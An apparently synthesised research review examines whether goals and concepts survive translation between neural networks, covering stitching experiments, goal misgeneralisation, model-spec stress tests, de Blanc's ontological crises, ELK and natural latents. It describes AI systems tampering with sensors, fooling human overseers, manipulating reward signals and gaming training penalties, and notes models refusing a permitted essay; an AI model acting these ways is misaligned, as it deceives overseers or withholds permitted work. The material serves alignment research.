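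The anchors were matching frames, obtained by replaying the same actions in two versions of the game or by recolouring the picture. In *R3L*, the controllers learned to drive from relative representations. The encoder keeps changing during such training, so the anchors' activations drift, and Maiorca notes that relative representations make this instability worse. Ricciardi and colleagues reduced the problem by averaging the anchors' activations over time. Ricciardi, Maiorca and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping representations in Reinforcement Learning via Semantic Alignment for Zero-Shot Stitching*, avoided the special training altogether by fitting an affine map between ordinary agents. These are the average returns, meaning the total reward per game:

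| Encoder trained with | Controller trained for | No translation | Relative representations | Affine map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red grass | Slow driving | 83 | 476 | 824 |
| Red grass | Reordered controls | 138 | 790 | 838 |
| Red grass | No idling | 252 | 817 | 853 |
| Blue grass | Slow driving | 95 | 564 | 746 |
| Blue grass | Reordered controls | 138 | 804 | 832 |
| Blue grass | No idling | 144 | 828 | 808 |
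| Distant camera | Slow driving | −49 | 303 | 762 |
| Distant camera | Reordered controls | 351 | 594 | 738 |
| Distant camera | No idling | 349 | 673 | 626 |

Ordinary agents trained as a whole on green grass scored 996 for slow driving, 879 with reordered controls and 889 without idling. Translation works well here, especially with the affine map, but only slow driving changes what earns a reward, and stitching lost most on that task. Reordering the controls changes only which output means "left", and removing the idle option doesn't change the aim of the game. With relative representations, much of the loss on slow driving existed before any stitching, since agents trained that way scored only 624. With the affine map, stitched slow drivers reached 75% to 83% of the ordinary agent's return. Ricciardi and colleagues call the map's results comparable to those of unstitched agents, which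 seems generous for this task. The returns also varied widely. For the blue-grass encoder, the standard deviation was 319, so some stitched agents must have done far worse than the average.

Results were worse in games less forgiving than CarRacing, where a driver can correct a small mistake a moment later. In LunarLander, which requires a soft landing on a platform, ordinary agents scored 192 to 221. Agents stitched with the affine map scored 8 to 52, and below −200 when the controller had been trained for weaker gravity. Yet across the two games, the translated activations had an average cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.99 with the receiver's own activations for matching frames. Ricciardi and colleagues suggest that a slight mismatch sends the lander off course and into a crash. In Pong, agents using relative representations scored 20 or 21 out of 21 when trained as a whole, but averaged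 between −7 and 8 when stitched. Ricciardi and colleagues attribute this drop to the precision that the game demands.

Acting can also take a system outside the data used to fit its map. The anchors come from games that a trained agent played, and Ricciardi and colleagues assume that these games cover most of what an agent will see. If a stitched agent drifts onto the grass, it may encounter frames that a good driver rarely produces. The map is least reliable on those frames, and its next mistake may take the car further off the track.

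None of these experiments specifies a goal explicitly. The goal is implicit in the controller's learned behavior, so a high return shows that the behavior still works, not that any particular concept kept its meaning. *BIFROST* (2026) describes a method in which the controller and a learned reward predictor both take activations from a space shared by two domains. This comes closer to transferring a goal, but the method trains one encoder on paired data from both domains, so it doesn't test a map between separately trained networks.

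### Winning without the concepts

A system can get a good result even when translation has lost the concepts completely. Pravetz (2026), in *Prism*, trained three agents to play Go on a 7×7 board, each by a different method. He sorted each agent's activations into 64 clusters, which he calls concepts, and trained a new controller that chooses moves from the cluster number alone. To transfer a controller, he matched one agent's clusters one-to-one with another's by cosine similarity.

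Two of the six transfers succeeded, winning 69.5% and 76.4% of games against a standard Go program, compared with 3.5% for random play. The quality of the match didn't predict success. One pair of agents had a very low similarity of 0.045 in both directions, but the transfer won 76.4% of games in one direction and 38.7% in the other. Pravetz attributes the difference mainly to the strength of the agent that supplied the controller.

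A different matching rule assigned all 64 clusters to a single cluster. The controller then made the same choice regardless of the board, and it won 97.2% of its games. A tester looking only at wins would have picked this map as the best translation, although it had erased every distinction between positions. The experiment covered only three agents and one small game, so its other results may not generalise, but this one still shows that winning isn't evidence that concepts survived.

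### Goals that fitted training and failed elsewhere

A goal can go wrong in the same way without any translation. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent on CoinRun, a game where it must get past obstacles to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent still dodged the obstacles skilfully but usually ignored the coin and ran to the end. They call it goal misgeneralisation when an agent keeps its abilities in a new situation but uses them to pursue the wrong goal.

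The cause is the same as in the case of the red circles and blue squares. "Reach the coin" and "go right" earned the same reward in every training level, so the reward couldn't distinguish them. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) calls this goal-environment ambiguity. In another experiment by Langosco and colleagues, an agent learned to reach a yellow line in a maze and then had to choose between a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem 89% of the time.

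Langosco and colleagues also found two different wrong goals inside one agent. The CoinRun agent had one part that chose actions and another, the critic, that predicted future reward. The critic gave its highest values near the wall at the end of the level, whether or not a coin was there. But when they made the wall passable, the agent ran straight through it in all 114 trials in which it reached the wall. Someone who wants to take a goal from a trained network might use the critic's predictions as the specification, and even a perfect translation of them would carry over a preference for walls.

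Putting the coin in a random place in 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the failures. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) explains why a smaller share may not be enough. If only 1 level in 1,000 separates the right goal from the wrong one, an agent that always pursues the wrong one loses at most 0.1% of the achievable reward, and training may stop before it removes such a small loss. In the paper's three maze games, ordinary training produced the wrong goal when the levels that separate the two goals made up less than about 1% of training in one game and less than about 10% in the other two.

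They then used methods that keep returning to levels where the agent falls furthest short of the best possible result. These methods usually coped with rarer cases. The strongest version worked for every nonzero share they tried, down to 1 level in 100,000, but it needed to be given the best possible result for each level. When it had to estimate that result, it did worse than ordinary training in the most complex game. A similar approach to translation would refit the map on outcomes where the translated score is furthest from the receiver's own, which requires producing such outcomes and running the receiver on them.

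Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, asked whether an agent's goals outside training can be predicted. They trained 298 agents to reach objects of particular shapes and colours, in one or two stages, and tested each on 276 pairs of objects. For the 108 agents trained without distracting objects, a single score for each object predicted which of two objects an agent would reach more often, and was right for about 90% of the pairs left out of the fit. The agents therefore had fairly consistent preferences about objects absent from training. Shape usually mattered more than colour, unlike in the maze with the yellow gem, and preferences from the first stage often survived the second. Two networks that now pursue the same goal equally well may therefore have different preferences in a new situation if they learned other goals earlier.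 A map that made their preferences agree there would misrepresent one of the networks.

### Goals stated in words

Companies set out many of their language models' goals in documents called model specifications. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) tested these specifications by looking for requests that different models answer differently. They drew 150,000 random pairs from a list of 3,307 values, such as "diplomatic cooperation". Language models then wrote requests that put the two values in each pair in conflict, including versions in which the user clearly favours one value.

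Twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI answered the requests. Another model scored each answer on two values, from 0 (strongly against the value) to 6 (strongly for it). The disagreement on a request is the larger of the two values' standard deviations across the twelve answers. If six answers score 6 on that value and six score 0, the disagreement is 3. More than 70,000 of about 300,000 requests produced substantial disagreement across most of the models.

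Some of this is to be expected, since different companies want different behaviour. The more telling test used five OpenAI models and the specification that OpenAI publishes for them. Three language models judged whether each answer complied, and the majority decided:

| Requests | At least one of the five answers fails | All five fail |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 23.9% | 1.1% |
| High disagreement among the OpenAI models | 82.1% | 5.1% |

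When models give very different answers, we would expect at least one to comply with the specification. Zhang and colleagues therefore take a failure by all five as a sign that the specification contradicts itself or is unclear. In one example, the instruction to assume good intentions conflicts with the rules on safety. The judges also disagreed often, with a kappa of 0.42 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). Zhang and colleagues attribute most of this disagreement to the specification's wording, but it also makes the failure rates less certain.

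The study tests goals stated in words, which each model interprets for itself, rather than learned maps that convert one model's activations into another's. It is still relevant to translation, because if two models act differently on the same written goal, the goal may have no single right answer in that case, and a better map can't fix that. Like every search for disagreement, the method misses errors that all the models share. Zhang and colleagues found one when all the OpenAI models refused to write an essay against vaccines, although the specification appears to allow it.

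### The missing experiment

None of these studies translates a goal specification between two networks, lets a system choose by the translated score, and checks the value of what it chose. A tester could do this with existing tools. The receiver supplies a concept direction, a fitted map supplies the translated scores, and the system picks the highest-scoring of $n$ candidate outcomes. The tester repeats this many times, with $n$ from ten to a million, and compares the average translated score of the chosen outcomes with the receiver's average score for them.

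If the errors are independent and normal, and the scores are centred on zero, the receiver's average should stay at $1/(1+v)$ of the translated average as $n$ grows. If the ratio falls instead, the errors probably have a heavy tail or get worse at extreme scores. A negative ratio suggests that the map has reversed the concept. Repeating the test with candidates from a new domain would show how much the change of domain adds to the loss, and people would need to judge some of the chosen outcomes in case the receiver is wrong about them. The LunarLander and Pong results suggest also testing a version where each choice determines the next set of candidates, because small errors may then build up in a way that single choices don't reveal.

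## When can a translation be guaranteed outside its fitting data?

Theorists can guarantee a translation on new inputs only by assuming something about those inputs, such as that both systems make the same predictions about them. Even then, the guarantee doesn't cover distinctions that don't affect any prediction, such as whether a diamond in a vault is real or a perfect fake. The main theoretical work concerns agents and their models of the world rather than maps between activation spaces, but it addresses the same question of how a goal stated in one set of concepts can apply in another.

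### When an agent replaces its model of the world

An agent that chooses actions by their predicted results needs a model of the world, also called an ontology, and its goal may be a function of that model's states. If the agent replaces the model, the goal may have no clear meaning in the new one. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) calls this an ontological crisis. For example, an agent might have the goal of keeping a room at a certain temperature, which its classical physics model defines by the movement of atoms. If it switches to a quantum model without clearly defined atoms, it no longer has a defined way to score outcomes.

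Programmers could avoid the crisis by defining the goal through the agent's inputs, such as a reward signal, because these don't change with the model. De Blanc rejects this because a reward signal only stands in for what people want, and the agent may manipulate it. *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) reports a similar argument, that agents will alter their observations to get a higher score. It proposes that programmers instead describe the objects they care about, so that the description will match them in whatever model the agent learns. This requires some assumptions about the environment.

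De Blanc translates the goal by fitting a map between the two models. Each model has a finite number of hidden states. The current state and the agent's action determine the probability of each next state, and the state determines the probabilities of the sensor readings. For each action $x$, the matrix $T_0^x$ holds the old model's transition probabilities, and $A_0$ holds its sensor probabilities. $T_1^x$ and $A_1$ are the corresponding matrices for the new model. The map $\phi$ gives each state of the new model a probability distribution over states of the old model, and $\psi$ maps in the other direction. If $U$ is the old goal, the value of a state in the new model is the average of $U$ over the old model's states, weighted by the probabilities $\phi$ gives them.

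The two maps should let either model stand in for the other:

1. Translate a new state into the old model with $\phi$.
2. Apply an action in the old model.
3. Translate the result back with $\psi$.
4. Compare it with the new model's own prediction.

The method does the same in the other direction and also compares the sensor predictions. It then chooses the $\phi$ and $\psi$ that minimise the total mismatch:

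$$\sum_x\Big[D\big(T_1^x\,\big\|\,\psi T_0^x\phi\big)+D\big(T_0^x\,\big\|\,\phi T_1^x\psi\big)\Big]+D\big(A_1\,\big\|\,A_0\phi\big)+D\big(A_0\,\big\|\,A_1\psi\big)$$

Here $D$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, added up over all states. (The formula printed in the paper has an extra map in each sensor term, which makes the matrix sizes disagree. This version follows the description in its text.)

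In de Blanc's example, an agent believes that it is in a corridor of four squares. It can move left or right, and it sees only whether it is at the left end, at the right end, or at neither. Its goal is to stand at the right end. It then learns that the corridor has five squares. The best of ten searches from random starting points gave this map:

| New square | Old square it corresponds to | Value under the translated goal |
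|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, about equally | 0 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 |

The goal translates as we would want. The three middle squares look identical to the agent, but the map distinguishes them by where the actions lead. If the goal had been to stand in old square 3, new square 4 would have a value of 1 and the middle square about 0.5.

De Blanc writes that a round trip through both maps nearly recovers the original state, but the new middle square comes back as itself only 28% of the time.

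### States with the same predictions but different value

A method that matches predictions can't distinguish two states that predict the same things. Suppose the old model has one state for a real diamond and one for a perfect fake. The camera shows the same picture in both, and the only action, waiting, changes neither. The new model has the same two states under unfamiliar names. The correct map has a mismatch of zero, but so does the map that swaps the two states, which would make the agent protect the fake. A round trip with the swapped map still returns every state exactly, as with the swap of "striped" and "furry", and no further observation can reveal the error.

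An action can distinguish two states that look the same if it affects them differently. Suppose the agent can replace a real diamond with a fake but can't turn a fake into a real one. The map that swaps real and fake then predicts the wrong result for that action, which makes its mismatch infinite.

If waiting is again the only action but the new model has a single state, "diamond on camera", the best map divides that state equally between real and fake. The split is equal even if the agent believes only one diamond in a million is fake, because the mismatch gives every state the same weight, however rare. If real diamonds are worth 1 and fakes 0, the new state would be worth 0.5.

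De Blanc calls his method ad hoc and notes that it takes too much computation for large models. It also needs a complete list of each model's states, which nobody has for a trained neural network.

### The direct translator and the human simulator

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center, studies a case in which the receiver is a person. In its example, an AI system guards a diamond in a vault full of sensors and machinery. Part of the system, the predictor, takes a plan of action and predicts what the camera will show. The system then picks a plan whose predicted video looks good to people. Some of these plans might involve replacing the diamond with a fake or tampering with the camera.

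To predict the video after tampering, the predictor has to represent the tampering in its internal state. Christiano and colleagues therefore want to train a second network, the reporter, to use that state to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?" People can supply reliable training answers only in cases they understand.

The report assumes that both the predictor and people reason with Bayes nets, networks of variables linked by probabilities. One possible reporter, the direct translator, computes the value of each variable in the human net from the variables in the predictor's net. Another, the human simulator, uses only the plan and the video to compute what a person would conclude from them.

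| What happens | Direct translator: is the diamond there? | Human simulator | A person watching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody touches the diamond | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A robber takes it in plain view | No | No | No |
| A robber takes it behind an obvious fake screen | No | No | No |
| A robber takes it behind a perfect fake screen | No | Yes | Yes |

The training data contain only cases like the first three, so both reporters fit them perfectly. If people mislabel some training cases, the human simulator fits better, because it copies their mistakes.

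The same problem affects concept disagreement if we treat the predictor as the sender and the person as the receiver. The human simulator always matches the person's judgement, so its disagreement is zero on every input. The direct translator disagrees strongly with the person exactly where the person is fooled. A tester who chose the map with the lowest disagreement would therefore reject the direct translator, which is the right map, even with test inputs from every domain. To tell which map is right, the tester has to know the truth in some cases where the person is wrong.

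Christiano and colleagues judge each proposed remedy by its worst case. A remedy fails if they can describe one possible predictor, however unlikely, for which training might still produce a bad reporter. Their counterexamples therefore show that a remedy could fail, but not that it usually would. They use this standard because they want a method that still works when AI systems become far more capable than people.

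### Remedies that improve the labels

One remedy is to have a person operate the vault, try to fool another person, and then supply the label. If the camera's software has a hundred weaknesses, the operator knows which one the plan exploits, while the observer may never think of it. A reporter that simulates the observer would get such cases wrong. But a reporter that simulates an ideal observer, who checks all hundred weaknesses, would fit the labels and still miss an attack based on physics that no person understands.

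AI assistants could help people understand and label harder cases. Christiano and colleagues reply that training a network may be a much more efficient way to acquire some knowledge than anything resembling science. Assistants able to explain everything the predictor has learned might take far more resources to train than the predictor did. If so, a reporter that simulates the best-informed people would fit all the labels but fail on whatever the assistants couldn't explain.

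The most ambitious proposal is to search for the change to people's model of the world that most improves their predictions. The best model might not contain anything that corresponds to a diamond. If so, people who adopted it would face an ontological crisis and no longer know how to label the videos.

### Penalties on the wrong reporter

The report's other remedies accept that both reporters fit the labels, and add a penalty during training that should fall more heavily on the human simulator:

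| What training penalises | Why the human simulator should do worse | How it could still win |
|---|---|---|
| Complexity | It has to contain a whole model of human reasoning | Translation is even more complex if the predictor's model is large enough |
| Computation time | It has to reason from scratch, while the translator reuses the predictor's work | The reasoning needed for the training questions may be easy |
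| Use of results that the predictor computes late | It needs the finished video, which comes last | What people will believe may be settled before what is true |
| Working with many different predictors | It needs only the video, so it works with almost any predictor | It can check for one particular predictor and answer nonsense for all others |
| Inconsistent answers across inputs | People may notice that it reports tampering only when the tampering is visible | It can learn to pass whatever checks people apply |

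In the third counterexample, a careful robber first makes the camera permanently show a diamond, and will steal the real one only if nobody can find out. Once the camera has been tampered with, people are certain to believe the diamond is safe, but it isn't yet certain whether the robber will steal it. A reporter that outputs "safe" as soon as either the diamond's safety or people's belief in it is certain can answer earlier than an honest one, so it gets a smaller penalty.

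Christiano and colleagues consider the arguments against penalising time and inconsistency far from conclusive, because well-chosen training questions might make honest translation the strategy with the lowest penalty. Christiano put the chance that the worst-case problem has a solution at perhaps 50%.

One proposal in the Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* was to reward reporters whose answers vary more, since the human simulator ignores most of what the predictor represents. The Center's counterexample is a simulator that uses the predictor's internal state as a source of random numbers to pick one of the situations people would consider possible given the video. Its answers vary more without being any more accurate.

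*two challenges for elk* raises another difficulty, that of distinguishing what a network believes from other things it represents. For example, a network that predicts people's behaviour has to represent their false beliefs, and a map could read those instead of the network's own beliefs.

Experimental results are more encouraging than the worst case. Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from “Quirky” Language Models*, trained language models to make systematic errors whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt. Linear probes, especially on middle layers, usually still found the right answer. A simple map can therefore recover knowledge that a model's output contradicts, at least when researchers have the right answers to check the probe against.

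*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) describes training a language model under evaluators of varying quality, then asking it to answer as if an ideal evaluator were judging it. The result still depends on how the model generalises, because "satisfy the evaluator" and "tell the truth" can fit the training cases equally well if even the best evaluator used never tells them apart.

### Would plain answers be enough for a goal?

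Christiano and colleagues ask the reporter only questions with a clear answer, such as whether the diamond is in the room. They exclude questions like whether an object that a machine assembled from atoms is really a strawberry. Clear questions alone seem too narrow for defining a goal, which has to cover situations nobody has thought about. Christiano and colleagues suggest that a person could instead judge only what happens to them over the next day and choose whom to trust with the next judgement, normally themselves a day later. Repeating this many times would produce judges who understand outcomes that today's person can't evaluate.

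A goal built this way requires translating only familiar concepts, such as whether a patient is in pain. But small errors in each choice of judge could add up. Christiano and colleagues accept this risk because people already take it whenever they make a decision that changes who they become. The scheme also assumes that the reporter is honest, so it can't make up for a reporter that is a human simulator.

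### Natural latents

*Why Care About Natural Latents?* starts from the view that people's goals depend on hidden variables, called latents, in their own models of the world, not on the position of every atom. In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) work out which latents another agent's model is sure to contain, provided two conditions hold. They consider two agents, Alice and Bob, who each have a probabilistic model of the same two observations, $X_1$ and $X_2$. The two models give the observations the same probabilities but may explain them with different latents.

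**Mediation.** A latent $\Lambda$ mediates if it accounts for everything the two observations have in common:

$$P(X_1,X_2\mid\Lambda)=P(X_1\mid\Lambda)\,P(X_2\mid\Lambda)$$

**Redundancy.** A latent is redundant if either observation alone determines it:

$$\Lambda=f_1(X_1)=f_2(X_2)$$

A latent that meets both conditions is called natural. The temperature of a gas in a sealed container comes close. Measuring any reasonably large portion of the gas gives nearly the same temperature. Once we know the temperature, observing the molecules in one portion gives us almost no further information about those in a distant one. Many pairs of observations have no natural latent. An exact one exists only if the observations share some value that can be computed from either, and are otherwise independent.

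Wentworth and Lorell prove that if Alice's latent mediates, it is guaranteed to be a function of any mediating latent Bob might use if and only if it is also redundant.

To prove the "if" part, we fix the value of Bob's latent. $X_1$ and $X_2$ are then independent, so $f_1(X_1)$ and $f_2(X_2)$ are too. But both equal Alice's latent, so Alice's latent is independent of itself and must be constant. Each value of Bob's latent therefore determines the value of Alice's.

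For the "only if" part, Bob could use $X_1$ itself as his latent, since knowing $X_1$ leaves nothing about it unknown, and he could likewise use $X_2$. If Alice's latent is a function of whichever latent Bob uses, each observation alone must determine Alice's latent, which is redundancy.

Translating a single concept requires less, because the "if" part of the theorem uses only redundancy on Alice's side and mediation on Bob's. Suppose we can tell whether an animal is striped from either half of a photograph, and the sender's activation accounts for everything the two halves have in common. Then the activation determines whether the animal is striped. The theorem doesn't guarantee that the map is affine or give a method for finding it.

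Real latents meet these conditions only approximately. Let $H(Y\mid Z)$ be the average uncertainty about $Y$, in bits, that remains once we know $Z$. The approximate version is

$$H(\Lambda_A\mid\Lambda_B)\;\le\;I(X_1;X_2\mid\Lambda_B)+H(\Lambda_A\mid X_1)+H(\Lambda_A\mid X_2)$$

The first term on the right measures how far Bob's latent fails to mediate, and the other two terms measure how far Alice's latent fails to be redundant.

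In Wentworth and Lorell's example, someone flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, notes whether heads or tails was more common, then flips it another 1,000 times. The two batches are independent given the coin's bias, so the first term is zero. The first batch determines its own majority exactly, and the second leaves 0.058 bits of uncertainty about that majority, so the bias leaves at most 0.058 bits. (They state the bound as 0.12 bits, which counts the larger redundancy error twice, and leave the sharper bound as an exercise.) For a yes-or-no question, 0.058 bits means the best guess is wrong at most 3% of the time.

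### Does the theorem apply outside the fitting data?

The theorem applies only to the distribution on which Alice and Bob agree. In the example of red circles and blue squares, $X_1$ is shape and $X_2$ is colour. Each determines the other in the original pictures, so "circle" and "red" are the same variable there, and both are natural latents. The theorem correctly guarantees that a sender that encodes only colour determines the shape in those pictures. The guarantee doesn't cover red squares, on which the translation is wrong.

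The approximate version has the same weakness as average concept disagreement. If 1 picture in 20,000 is mismatched, knowing the colour leaves only about 0.0008 bits of uncertainty about the shape, but this rises to a full bit if a shift makes colour and shape unrelated.

Nearly equal predictions don't guarantee nearly equivalent latents. *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures*, a post from the same line of research, gives a counterexample. Suppose $X_1$ and $X_2$ each consist of a million random bits. Alice is almost certain that the two are identical, and Bob is almost certain that they are unrelated, but each gives the other's view a probability of about $2^{-50}$. The Kullback–Leibler divergence between their predictions is only about 50 bits in either direction. Yet Alice's natural latent contains all million bits and Bob's contains none, though both meet the conditions to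 within about a billionth of a bit. Nielsen and colleagues similarly found that nearly equal probabilities in classifiers didn't imply linearly related representations.

One reader replied that such a jump may be reasonable, since a single short experimental result can make scientists adopt very different concepts. The post suggests that 50 bits may not count as close agreement. It also gives a partial fix, which constructs each agent's latent by resampling every observation given the others. Latents made this way stay similar when the agents' predictions are similar, but the bound gets worse with more observations.

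*A Robust Natural Latent Over A Mixed Distribution* is more directly useful for a change of domain. It presents a theorem for data that mix several distributions, such as daylight and infrared photographs. If a latent stays natural when the proportions change, it is approximately natural on each kind of data separately. In the colour example, "red" would fail this test once the mixture included mismatched pictures and their share grew. The theorem doesn't cover a domain that nobody has sampled, because the mixture has to include the new kind of data.

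An alternative definition allows noisy latents, which the observations don't fully determine. An example is the exact bias of a coin, which 1,000 flips reveal only to within about 3 percentage points. *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)* claimed that whenever such a latent exists, one that the observations nearly determine also exists, with a comparable error. In *Small Steps Towards Proving Stochastic → Deterministic Natural Latent*, Alfred and Jeremy report finding a fatal flaw in the proof after about 20 hours of work. A year later, the original post now announces a new proof.

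### Which assumptions could a stress test refute?

A test can refute most of the assumptions behind these translations:

| Assumption | Finding that would refute it |
|---|---|
| Matching the predictions of two models preserves the goal | Two states with different value that can trade places without changing any prediction |
| Training on labelled cases produces a direct translator | The reporter gives the human answer in a case where the tester knows people are wrong |
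| The two systems make the same predictions | An event to which they give clearly different probabilities |
| The concept is redundant | Photographs whose two halves often give different concept scores |
| The sender's activation mediates | One half of a photograph helps to predict the other even when the activation is known |

Redundancy is the easiest to test on networks, because the tester only has to cover half of each photograph and compare the receiver's scores. Mediation is much harder to confirm, since the two halves may be related in ways the tester didn't check. Image classifiers probably fail it, because they can work without keeping details such as the exact shade of grass that runs through both halves. A failure removes the guarantee, but the translation may still work. The theorem requires redundancy only to rule out failure for every possible Bob, and a tester usually cares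 about one particular sender.

Suppose two inputs produce the same sender activation but different receiver concepts. If both can occur in the distribution that the exact theorem covers, they contradict its conclusion, so at least one of its assumptions must be false. To contradict the approximate version, such pairs must also be common enough to exceed its bound. Even within the bound, a system that picks the highest score may choose mostly from the few cases where the translation is wrong.

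No test based on the same observations can tell a real diamond from a perfect fake. If the two lead to the same predictions under every action, "real" isn't a function of the observations, so it can't be a natural latent over them. A person labelling the videos can't tell them apart either, and de Blanc's method can swap them. A new sensor, such as a scale under the diamond, could reveal the difference if the fake has a different weight. Christiano and colleagues recommend many independent sensors but don't want to rely on them, because a capable system might find plans that fool those too.
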